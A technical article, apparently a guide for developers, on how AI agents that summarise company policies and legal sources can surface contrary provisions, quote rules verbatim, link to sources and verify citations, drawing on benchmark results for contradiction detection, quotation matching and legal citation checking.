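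An earlier test in the same study measured omissions more directly. A model compared o1's summaries with those on a Swiss law blog and scored the bias from missing points on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge's summaries averaged about 6.5. The prosecutor's scored 0.15 higher, and those of the three kinds of lawyer about half a point higher. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the judge's average.

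Human readers noticed a much larger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The sample is small, but it suggests that a role affects the overall impression more than it affects which facts are included. The lawyers' summaries were longer on average than the others but included fewer facts, probably because they devoted more words to argument. In the data-sharing case, such a note might mention Standard 7.3 but describe the approval as routine.

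#### Searching for contrary provisions

A second model can look for provisions that would forbid the transfer, delay it or add a condition. It receives the rules and the facts of the case, but not the first agent's note. If the system uses retrieval, the second model also searches for each feature of the case separately, such as "outside the region" and "storage". Those searches find Standard 7.3, whereas the original question led to clause 4.1.

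The second model should make its list before anyone compares it with the note, because the judges in the study of clinical notes did better when they had specific facts to check. The question should also allow the answer "none found", so the model is less likely to invent a clause.

This takes at least one more search and one more model call per case, and someone has to deal with irrelevant results. The evidence for it is indirect. Cho and colleagues recommend checking for omissions before one agent hands its summary to another, but did not test this. Their results also suggest that merely telling the second model to act as an opponent may change its tone more than the provisions it finds. The specific question and the extra search terms are likely to matter more than the role.

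### When the agent doesn't recognise the conflict

An agent can also read both provisions without seeing that one affects the other. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model rewrite passages in real contracts, which produced more than 7,500 flawed versions. In one, the model narrowed the definition of "content" from information in any medium to only text and images. A later section still gave a party the right to perform the content publicly, which makes little sense without sound or video.

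The researchers asked four models whether a contract contained any discrepancy and separately asked them to find the faulty passages. The table shows the results for direct contradictions between parts of the same commercial contract.

| Model | Correct yes/no answers | Planted contradictions missed | Flagged passages that matched no planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 73.0% | 76.2% |
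| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 58.7% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1% | 54.8% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9% | 62.3% | 75.6% |

Every model missed more than half of the contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for 90% of the altered contracts, but its overall accuracy implies that it also did so for nearly all the unaltered ones. Roy Choudhury and colleagues write that an example in the prompt helped models find more flaws, but three of the four models missed slightly more of these contradictions with the example, and the fourth missed about as many as before.

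Some of the apparent false alarms may be real flaws, since a long commercial contract can contain discrepancies that nobody planted. The models were fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones may do better. Their task was also harder than the agent's, because they had to search a whole contract for any problem, while the agent only has to find the provisions that affect one request.

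#### A conflict in the US tax code

A smaller study, *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025), suggests that it matters how precisely the prompt points to the conflict. It examined section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude some of the profit on a home sale from taxable income. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a couple who both qualify. Someone who sells early because of a new job gets a reduced limit, but the section doesn't make clear which limit to reduce when only one spouse has lived in the home long enough.

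In the test case, the husband meets the two-year requirement and the wife has completed 12 of the 24 months. The two readings give:

Separate limits added together: $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000

Joint limit reduced: 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

The researchers gave GPT-4o the section and tried three prompts. It failed when asked to find any inconsistencies, and again when told that two rules sometimes give different outcomes. It succeeded only when the prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase, "whichever is applicable", which a user could do only after finding the problem themselves.

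They then repeated the test with a second version of the rules added to the prompt, written in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. GPT-4o again succeeded only with the third prompt, and this time it didn't cite the paragraph behind one of the two readings. A manager given a note based on that answer would learn of the conflict but see the rule behind only one of the readings.

Running the program gave better results. It calculated both amounts while varying how long ago one spouse had last used the exclusion. For m months, up to 24, the difference between the readings is:

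$250,000 × (1 − m/24)

At one month, the couple could exclude either $260,417 or $20,833, depending on the reading. Both readings gave the same amount from 24 months onwards. The program gave the same result every time and matched an independent program by the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, who had identified the conflict earlier.

Yadamsuren and colleagues report 100% success for the program and 33% for GPT-4o, but the comparison isn't fair. The first version of the program contained only one of the two readings, so it could not detect any conflict between them. The researchers corrected this and three other errors with help from GPT-5 and Lawsky's code. The program could then find every set of facts where the readings differ, but only after someone had supplied both. The GPT-4o results are also limited because they come from one run of each prompt, scored by one person.

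#### Comparing provisions in pairs

Instead of asking a model to search a whole document for conflicts, a system can show it two provisions at a time. If the two company documents have 200 provisions between them, comparing every pair would take:

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons

The agent only needs to compare each clause it relies on, such as clause 4.1, with the other 199 provisions.

It is better to ask "Could the second provision change whether staff may do what the first one permits in this case?" than "Do these provisions contradict each other?" For clause 4.1 and Standard 7.3, the correct answer to the question about contradiction is "no", because staff can obey both.

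Some evidence suggests that models can judge whether two passages conflict when given both. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues built their test, a Gemini model compared each altered passage with the text it was meant to contradict and kept only clear contradictions. Three language-technology researchers checked a sample and agreed with more than 98% of the cases. But the model had also received an explanation of each supposed conflict, and the figure doesn't measure how many real contradictions the model rejected.

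Quoting rules in pairs can also hide a conflict among three of them. Suppose one clause requires a reply within five days, a second requires a three-day security check before any reply, and a third requires a three-day legal review between the check and the reply. Staff could obey any two of these clauses but not all three, because the check and the review together take six days.

### Conflicts that a precedence clause settles

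The manager may not have to resolve a conflict after finding it. In the tax example, under a US Treasury regulation, couples add their separate limits together, so the answer is $375,000. A note that presented the two readings as an open question would describe the statute accurately, but it would mislead readers about the law because the regulation settles the question.

A *precedence clause*, like the ranking in US government contracts, does the same job in a contract or policy. Suppose the Data Sharing Policy also had a clause 4.6: "An approved vendor may store customer records abroad without further approval." This really would conflict with Standard 7.3, which requires an approval that clause 4.6 says is unnecessary. If the policy added "Where this policy and the Security Standard conflict, the Security Standard prevails", the note should quote Standard 7.3 and the precedence clause.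 It could briefly mention clause 4.6, in case the manager has seen it and wonders why it doesn't apply.

If there is no precedence clause, the agent should quote both provisions and state that it found nothing to settle the conflict, rather than choose the one that suits the request. The manager may also lack the authority to choose, and may need to ask whoever is responsible for the two documents.

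An agent can also wrongly apply a precedence clause to provisions that don't conflict. Suppose clause 4.6 did not exist and the company's rules gave priority to the Data Sharing Policy instead. The agent might then drop Standard 7.3 because clause 4.1 "prevails", even though the two provisions don't conflict and both apply.

### How much contrary text is enough

An agent could avoid leaving out a contrary provision by quoting everything, but the manager would then have to read the full documents again. Passing on every suspected conflict would also leave the manager with extra passages to sort through. At the rates in the contract test, between five and eight of every ten passages that a model flagged would match no planted flaw.

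Celsus's rule requires the adviser to read everything, while Rule 106 and the model ethics rule limit what a lawyer must put before the court. The agent could divide its work the same way, reading all the provisions but quoting only those that matter to the request.

A simple test is to remove a provision and see whether the answer changes. This works for the ordinary records, because without Standard 7.3 the answer changes from "not yet" to "yes". It fails for the health records, which lack both written consent and the security officer's approval. Removing either provision alone leaves the answer at "not yet", so an agent using this test could leave out Standard 7.3 or clause 4.2 because the other still blocks the transfer.

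The test therefore has to allow for facts that could still change. For a health record going abroad to an approved vendor, the earlier test for a single record reduces to written consent and the security officer's approval:

C and S

Without Standard 7.3, only C would remain, and the answer would change when the customer consents but the officer hasn't approved. Standard 7.3 therefore belongs in the note. The agent can leave out the clause on paper archives because omitting it wouldn't change the answer.

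The note gets longer as the agent allows for more facts to change. If the vendor, the type of record and the storage location could all change, almost every clause in both documents might matter. The agent should therefore treat the request as fixed, apart from the missing approvals, and tell the manager which facts it has assumed. It should also name the documents it searched, so that a manager who sees only the Data Sharing Policy listed has a chance to ask about the Security Standard.

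## Verbatim excerpts with links to the source

A note to the manager should include the exact words of clause 4.1, clause 4.2 and Standard 7.3 alongside any paraphrase. Developers can make sure these words are genuine in two ways. In *quote and check*, the model writes a quotation and a program looks for it in the source. In *point and copy*, the model names a passage by its identifier and a program copies the text into the note.

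### Two ways to produce an excerpt

For clause 4.2, quote and check has four steps:

1. The agent writes a sentence for the manager, such as "Health records need the customer's written consent."
2. It adds a quotation and a reference to Data Sharing Policy 4.2.
3. A program searches the policy for the quoted words.
4. If the program finds them, the note goes to the manager. Otherwise the program removes the quotation, sends the note back to the agent or adds a warning.

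This catches the misquotation "unless the customer has agreed", because the policy doesn't contain those words. It also catches a quotation from the invented clause 4.4.

Point and copy starts with the policy itself:

1. A program divides the policy into passages and gives each one an identifier, such as P1 for clause 4.1 and P2 for clause 4.2.
2. The agent reads the passages with their identifiers.
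3. It writes its sentence and adds only "P2".
4. A program looks up P2 and copies its text into the note.

The agent never writes the quoted words, so it can't alter them, but it can choose the wrong passage. If it names P1 after the sentence about consent, the manager gets an exact quotation about approved vendors instead of consent.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system in which the model produces short references and software turns each one into the quoted text and its location. The software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which the software leaves whole. Anthropic has described the references as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents supplied.

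That guarantee doesn't cover the choice of passage. Anthropic reports that the feature chose citations better than prompting did, but the company was testing its own product. The feature also doesn't guarantee that every statement gets a citation. Anthropic warns that a request for only structured data may return few citations or none, and tells developers to check that each value has one. In the launch announcement, Anthropic quotes Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in an assistant for lawyers and tax advisers, as finding links to primary sources much easier to build this way, which is evidence that the feature is convenient but not that it is accurate.

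Where the program divides the text matters a lot for rules. Suppose clause 4.2 put its exception for health records in one sentence and the effect of written consent in the next. If the program split the policy into sentences, the agent could cite the exception without the sentence about consent. Keeping each provision in one block would keep both sentences together.

OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, also recommends citing blocks for most systems. Blocks are usually easier for the model to cite than line numbers, and more useful to readers than a reference to a whole document. In the guide's sample employee handbook, the first line lets employees work remotely up to three days a week, the second requires a manager's approval for more, and the third mentions exceptions for approved accommodations. An agent that cited only the first line would quote the handbook accurately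 but leave out the exceptions.

The guide's sample contract is safer to quote because the line that requires thirty days' notice also contains "unless superseded by a customer-specific addendum". A program that copies the whole line includes the exception, though the reader still has to find the addendum.

Longer excerpts take more time to read, but they cost no more to produce with Anthropic's feature, because the company doesn't charge for the copied text as output. In quote and check, the model writes every word of a quotation as output, so developers have a reason to ask for short ones.

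If the model writes identifiers as ordinary text, it can invent one. OpenAI's sample prompts forbid inventing identifiers, but a program should also check them. Software from eCourtDate, which supplies chatbots for courts, ignores a marker whose number is outside the range of retrieved passages. This prevents a false excerpt, but the user may still see the sentence before the marker without a source. In the data-sharing case, it would be safer to return such a sentence to the agent.

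### Exact and normalised matches

Quote and check needs a rule for what counts as a match. An *exact match* requires every character to be the same. It gives the same result every time and never accepts "a vendor" for "an approved vendor", but it rejects genuine quotations that differ only in a line break or the style of quotation mark.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a program for collecting facts about plants and animals. The program checked about 5.4 million quotations and found 90.12% of them word for word in the stored text. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks with an extra character or because their source text was in another part of the database, so the nearly 10% that failed were not all invented.

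Models also differ widely in how exactly they copy. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 80% from GPT-5.4 and 42% from Mistral Small 4. A model with 89% accuracy on this task classified most of the unmatched excerpts as faithful paraphrases or as differing from the source only in formatting. A faithful paraphrase may do little harm in a veterinary answer, but it is still a misquotation when it appears in quotation marks in a note about rules.

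A *normalised match* removes small differences before comparing the texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, put the quotation and the source into lower case, standardise dashes and quotation marks, reduce repeated spaces to one, and remove list bullets and reference markers. Most of this is safe for rules, but the change to lower case may not be. Contracts often capitalise defined terms, so "Vendor" could mean a company on the approved list and "vendor" any supplier. A program that checks contracts should keep the capitals.

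Both methods test only the words the agent quoted. "Clause 4.1 does not apply to health records" is an exact match even though it stops just before "unless". To reveal such omissions, the program can show the manager the whole clause containing each match.

### Quotations with an ellipsis

In an *elided match*, a quotation with an ellipsis counts as matching if the source contains the text on both sides of the ellipsis. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark covers citations in court filings, instruct their AI checkers that an ellipsis may only replace omitted text. Zhang and colleagues require the quoted parts to appear in the cited section in their original order. Their program ignores parts shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones.

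A quotation from a statute can reasonably skip text between the quoted parts. Many provisions open with words that apply to a list of lettered paragraphs, and a lawyer may quote the opening and only the paragraph that matters. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, found that the model Nemotron often did the same. A search for the whole quotation would have rejected these as fabricated, so the checking program accepts separate pieces if each appears word for word in the act.

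But an ellipsis can also hide an exception. Suppose the Data Sharing Policy had this clause:

"An approved vendor may keep customer records, unless the contract has ended, for up to two years."

An agent could quote the rule as "An approved vendor may keep customer records ... for up to two years." Both parts appear in the rule in that order, so the program accepts the quotation. A manager would then let a former vendor keep the records.

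An ellipsis can even reverse a rule. An agent could join clauses 4.1 and 4.2 like this:

"Staff may share customer records with an approved vendor ... unless the customer has consented in writing."

This excerpt also passes if the program treats the two clauses as one section, even though it makes consent a reason not to share. Zhang and colleagues' program would also miss an invented word between two ellipses, because it ignores very short parts.

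Once the program has found both parts, it can also identify the words the agent left out and print them in the note. A simpler solution is to forbid ellipses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 11 of the 14 models needed an elided match for at most 0.3% of their quotations, and GPT-5.4 needed none. In *VetScore*, GPT-5.4 used ellipses often, and its match rate rose from 80% to 93% when the program allowed them. The two studies gave GPT-5.4 different tasks and instructions, so a developer may be able to prevent most ellipses through the prompt, though neither study tested this.

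### Similarity scores and cut-offs

A *fuzzy match* accepts a quotation that is close enough to the source. The program calculates a similarity score and compares it with a cut-off. A common score is:

2M / T

M is the number of matching tokens, which here are simply words, and T is the total number of tokens in both texts. Identical texts score 1. Clause 4.1 has nine words, and "Staff may share customer records with a vendor" has eight. Seven of them match, so the score is:

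(2 × 7) / (9 + 8) = 14/17 ≈ 0.82

The sentence scores 0.82 although it has lost the word "approved", on which the permission depends. The table compares this with three other changes.

| Change to the quotation | Score | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "an approved vendor" becomes "a vendor" | 14/17 ≈ 0.82 | Any vendor will do |
| "an approved vendor" becomes "approved vendors" | 14/17 ≈ 0.82 | None |
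| Clause 4.2 loses "in writing" | 26/28 ≈ 0.93 | A spoken yes is enough |
| Clause 4.2 loses "not" | 28/29 ≈ 0.97 | The permission covers health records |

The change that reverses clause 4.2 gets the highest score, and a harmless change to clause 4.1 gets the same score as a serious one, so no cut-off can separate harmless changes from serious ones. Longer quotations make this worse because a single missing word affects the score less.

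Published cut-offs are hard to compare because programs calculate their scores differently. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) uses RapidFuzz, a library that scores the overlap between texts from 0 to 100. At a cut-off of 80, equivalent to 0.8, 7.74% of the quotations failed. Lowering the cut-off to 70 reduced this to 6.14%, while leaving out material from tables and figures reduced it to 1.44% at the original cut-off of 80. Rules often put fees and thresholds in tables, so a program may reject many genuine quotations of them.

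Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, a system that checks whether the ideas in research papers are new, use a cut-off of 0.6. This looks more lenient, but the score isn't 2M/T. Their program looks for separate stretches of the quotation in the source and calculates:

0.7c + 0.3h

Here h is the share of stretches with at least 60% of their tokens in the source, and c is the average share of matching tokens within those stretches. The program halves the result if the matches are more than 300 tokens apart.

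If the program treated the sentence with "a vendor" as one stretch, seven of its eight words would match, for a score of about 0.91. A quotation with one genuine stretch and one invented stretch would also pass:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

But two genuine stretches more than 300 tokens apart would score only 0.5 and fail. The cut-off of 0.6 can therefore be looser or stricter than 0.8, depending on the quotation.

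*YourBench* (2025), a tool for building tests, counts characters and uses the stretch of the source that scores highest. By its formula, the sentence with "a vendor" scores about 0.93. The best stretch of clause 4.1 ends at "with an", so the comparison doesn't include "approved".

*mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' public writing and talks into instructions for agents, tries an exact match first and then a fuzzy match with a cut-off of 0.82. If the fuzzy match used 2M/T, the sentence with "a vendor" would barely pass. *mimeo* also accepts quotations of fewer than 20 characters without checking them, so it would accept "A manager may waive", the 19-character quotation from the invented clause 4.4.

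Developers built these tools for research papers and similar material, where a slightly wrong quotation can still lead the reader to the right passage. A program for governing rules can also use fuzzy matching to find the passage the agent probably meant, but it should then replace the agent's wording with the source's.

### How often genuine quotations support the claim

Even an exact quotation may not fully support the sentence before it. *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, measured how often models provide quotations that support the whole sentence.

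Zhang and colleagues built a system that answers questions from four US clinical guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They used GPT-4o-mini to write three questions for each of 74 guideline subsections, 222 in total: a factual question, a question describing a patient, and a question about how to discuss the recommendation with a patient. They gave all 14 models the same retrieved sections so that differences in search could not affect the comparison. They prompted the models to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a section identifier and a short exact quotation.

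They then checked the answers in four stages:

1. A model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. A program searched the cited section for the quotation and accepted exact, normalised and elided matches.
4. A judge model read the question, the claim and the quotations that had passed, and decided whether they supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

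The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims.

| Model | With a citation | With a verbatim quotation | With full support | With full support after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
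| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost claims at every stage. It sometimes ended with a recap that had no citation, and only 69% of its quotations passed the verbatim check. Most of the larger models copied almost perfectly, and all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed. Point and copy would hardly improve the wording of such a model's quotations, though it could help a smaller model a great deal.

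Claude Opus 5's problem was that its quotations often supported only part of a claim. It made 658 claims and gave a verified quotation for 645 of them. The quotations fully supported 244 claims, partly supported 399, did not support two and contradicted none. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the reason but did not mention the 12th week. A note to the manager would have the same fault if it gave a deadline but quoted a clause that did not include one.

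In 347 of the 401 claims without full support, the model added something that wasn't in the quotation. In 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, as when "may consider" becomes "should", and in nine it covered more people. These 49 claims, about 8% of those with a verified quotation, are the closest to paraphrase drift. In each one, the reader could have seen the difference by comparing the claim with the quotation beside it.

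Longer sentences are harder to support, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

The prompt was also partly responsible because it asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 88.2%. Of the 14 models, only GPT-4.1 mini got worse. The quotations became about 27% longer on average, but reading the extra text is less work for a manager than searching the policy.

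#### Recovering the missing evidence

The researchers also tested whether the sections the models had read contained the missing evidence. They used the partly supported claims that had an unsupported addition, 345 of them for Claude Opus 5. A model received the question, the claim and all the retrieved sections, and copied passages that supported the whole claim. A program then checked that these passages were genuine.

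This found evidence for 316 of the 345 claims. Together with the 244 that already had full support, they make up 85.1% of the total:

(244 + 316) / 658 ≈ 0.851

So most of the extra details probably came from the guidelines, but Claude Opus 5 had failed to quote the relevant words. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the program checked only the wording of the new passages, and the same model that found them decided they were sufficient.

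An agent could use the same step before it sends a note. If the quotation doesn't support part of a sentence in the note, the agent can search the policy again and either add the missing words to the quotation or remove the unsupported part.

#### Limits of the study

The percentages vary by judge and by run. Two authors labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the main judge on about 90% of them. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims with a verified quotation, compared with 37.8% under the main judge. In two repeat runs, about 43% of all Claude Opus 5's claims had full support, compared with 37.1% in the original run. Claude Opus 5 scored far below GPT-5.4 in every run and with every judge.

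The questions were synthetic, and each had an answer in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues call this a nearly best-case setting, and models might do worse on questions that the sources don't answer. Clinical guidelines also differ from law, because they mostly recommend treatments for groups of patients, while a legal provision may depend on a definition or an exception elsewhere.

The study did not measure completeness either, so a note that only stated and quoted clause 4.1 would score 100%.

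### What a link adds

A link lets the manager read the text around an excerpt. If the link opens the Data Sharing Policy at clause 4.1, clause 4.2 is directly below. Standard 7.3 still needs its own excerpt and link.

A link can also show which version of the rules the agent used. OpenAI's sample handbook comes with a web address and the date of its last update. Anthropic's feature lets developers give the model a document's title and other details, such as its date, but the model can't cite from those fields. The software should therefore print the version and date next to the excerpt.

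If the company has supplied last year's edition of the rules, a verbatim check can't catch an outdated rule, and the link opens the same old text. Zhang and colleagues mention the same problem with guidelines.

### What breaks a link

Links differ in how precisely they lead to a passage and how well they survive changes to the document.

| The link opens | What the manager sees | What can go wrong |
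|---|---|---|
| The whole document | The first page | The manager has to search for the clause |
| A page of a PDF | The page with the clause | A new edition moves the clause to another page |
| A range of characters | The exact words | Any earlier insertion or deletion shifts the range |
| A clause number | The whole clause | The company renumbers its clauses |

Anthropic's feature gives page numbers for PDFs and character ranges for plain text. Clause 4.1 has 57 characters, including the full stop, so if a plain text file begins with it, its range is 0 to 57. Adding "Version 2" and a space at the top shifts the text by ten characters, and the old range then ends at "with an approv". A reader would notice the cut-off word, but after a larger shift the old range could cover a different rule that looks complete.

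Clause numbers are more stable. On a web page, each clause can have an anchor, a hidden marker that a link can point to. But if the company inserts a new clause 4.2, the old one becomes 4.3, and a link to 4.2 opens the wrong rule. OpenAI advises developers to keep the same identifier for the same source. For a policy, this means giving each clause an identifier that stays the same when its number changes.

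To help detect these problems, a program can search the current policy for the saved excerpt before the manager opens the note. If the excerpt is missing, the wording may have changed since the agent read the policy. The note can then link to both the current version and a saved copy of the one the agent used. The date of the request may determine which version governs, so the manager needs to know that date and the date of each version.

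Some links don't open. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark in which a model looks up citations online, treats a citation as undecided if the site is down, blocks access or no longer has the page. A dead link doesn't prove that a citation is false. The manager may also be unable to open an internal document if the agent has permission to read it and the manager doesn't. The note should therefore always contain the excerpt, with the document's name, version and clause number, so that someone else can find the passage.

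A system may also switch to less precise links. Glean, which makes search software for businesses, offers links to specific places in company documents. According to Glean's *Deep Linked Citations*, these links work only with certain models and settings, and otherwise users get ordinary document citations. A manager who usually lands on the right clause might then have to search a long policy for it.

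The agent may be unable to cite an old signed contract that exists only as a scan, because Anthropic's citation feature can't cite PDFs that consist only of images. The company would first have to convert the scan to text. Someone should then compare the text with the original, because a quotation that repeats a conversion error would still pass a verbatim check against the converted text.

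## Automated citation verification

A verbatim check shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. Before relying on a citation, a manager also needs to know that the clause exists, is still in force and supports the sentence that cites it. Software can check these points in seven steps.

| Step | What the checker needs | How it does the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract each citation, with its claim and any quotation | The note | A program if citations follow a fixed format, otherwise a model |
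| 2. Confirm that the source exists | A complete list of documents and provisions | Lookup |
| 3. Confirm that it is in force | The dates of each version and, for court decisions, later rulings | Lookup if someone keeps such a record, otherwise judgment |
| 4. Match the name to the reference | The official title behind each reference | Lookup, with some judgment for short names |
| 5. Match the quotation | The full text of the source | Text search |
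| 6. Open the pinpoint | Text with page or clause numbers | Lookup |
| 7. Decide whether the passage supports the claim | The claim, the passage and often the provisions around it | Judgment |

Checking first that a cited clause exists saves work. If a lookup shows that there is no clause 4.4, nobody needs to judge whether it supports the claim.

Extraction matters because the later steps never check a citation it misses. In a legal brief, the case name, number, quotation and claim may be spread over several sentences. To build their benchmark, Liu and colleagues used CourtListener's lookup service to find the case numbers, a pattern-matching program to find the pages, and a language model to pick out the names, quotations and claims. They kept the model's output only if it appeared word for word in the brief.

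To check whether a case name matches its citation, a program mostly needs to look up the citation in a database. When a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", the database listed that citation under *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* But a program that required identical names would also reject "FOP Lodge No. 89", a harmless short form of "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".

Checking that a source is still in force can be much harder. A federal appeals court vacated its judgment in *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* after rehearing the case, but its first opinion is still in the law reports, so an existence check would find it. CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. For a company policy, a program can compare the date of the request with the dates of each version of clause 4.2, if the company has kept them. But if a new policy changes an old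 one without naming it, the program can't detect the change this way, and somebody has to read both policies.

### How many planted errors agents find

The benchmark from Liu and colleagues at Princeton University has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain one of the five kinds of error described earlier. Of the texts, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written filings became common. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are the older model-written statements of case holdings, most of which are wrong.

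The researchers gave five models eight possible actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web, opening an opinion and searching its text. After each action, the model updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and claim as correct, false or pending. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

Recall is the share of the errors that the agent flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were errors. The F1 score combines them:

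F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%, which gives an F1 of 55.0%. Without tools, it found 58.2% of the errors. The table shows the recall of two of the agents for each kind of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% |
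| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores on non-existent citations are partly due to how the researchers made the citations. They used series of law reports that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", to be sure that each citation was false. An invented citation in a real filing may name a genuine series and a plausible page, so it could be harder to detect.

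The 83.2% figure for misrepresented content may also be too high. About 258 of the 416 misrepresentations appear to come from the older set of model answers, which often got a case's main point wrong. A brief that slightly overstates what a court decided may be harder for an agent to catch. The figure for wrong pinpoints has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It spent more than a third of them searching within opinions, while Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, spent nearly half of its steps on citation lookups. This helps explain GPT-5's better results on quotations and content, which an agent can't check without reading the opinion. But GPT-5 also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in about 40% of excerpts, and in 29.5% it reached the limit of 30 steps. It missed 36.7% of the errors it failed to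 catch because it ran out of steps, and another 30.6% because it stopped early, overlooked part of a citation or gave its answer in the wrong format.

Full documents would take far more steps than excerpts. GPT-5 took roughly four steps per citation on the excerpts, which contain about 3.5 citations each. At that rate, the longest brief collected, with over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps.

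Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. It had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and the highest F1, at 68.8%. It raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more than twice as many errors. A law clerk who must catch every error might prefer GPT-5, while a busy lawyer might find Claude Code more useful. Its reported recall on wrong pinpoints is 3.6%, but that figure is doubtful because the reported margin of error, 14 points, can't be right: it would allow a recall below zero.

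### Why agents flag sound citations

GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The test used 30% of the texts, so it should have included about 330 errors. If so, GPT-5 flagged nearly 700 passages, of which about 400 were sound, or roughly one false alarm per excerpt.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. The test texts included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, often because they used numbers from the subscription databases Westlaw or Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

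GPT-5 did better because it searched the web when CourtListener had no record of a citation. For "2006 WL 644442", a citation to *Walters v. Benedict College*, it found a document on a federal government site that cited the same case. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations this way and left another 33 pending. However, filings with invented citations also end up online, so finding the same citation in a second document doesn't prove that the case exists.

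Claude Code searched for the opinion's content instead of its number. This can confirm that the case exists but leaves the number unchecked.

Closed databases also make it hard to check pinpoints. The page numbers of many opinions are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found both quoted phrases in a Supreme Court opinion but could not confirm whether they were on the cited pages, so it correctly left the pinpoint pending.

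Liu and colleagues point out that this disadvantages people without lawyers, who can't afford the databases they would need to check an AI-written draft. The official system for US federal court records charges by the page, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a failed lookup there is much stronger evidence that a case doesn't exist.

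Missing records explain only part of the problem. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33 of the 132 citations, perhaps a tenth of its estimated 400 false alarms. Many of the rest may come from doubtful judgments about pages and content, but Liu and colleagues do not break the false alarms down by cause.

A few apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers. One brief put "so theoretical and broad" in quotation marks where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". Another cited volume 587 of a series of reports instead of volume 567. The researchers found more than ten such errors and corrected their answer key.

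### The right case but the wrong page

The Princeton agents had to find each source before they could judge it, so they could miss an error through either poor search or poor judgment. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested judgment alone. The model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. It had to answer whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

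The citations came from two existing collections, one of court opinions and one of legal briefs. Verma assumed that the original citations were sound and made faulty ones by three methods:

- replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document
- replacing it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion
- keeping the case but changing the page

Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the cases taken from the same opinion, which could be tested only with the collection of opinions. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but did not test this.

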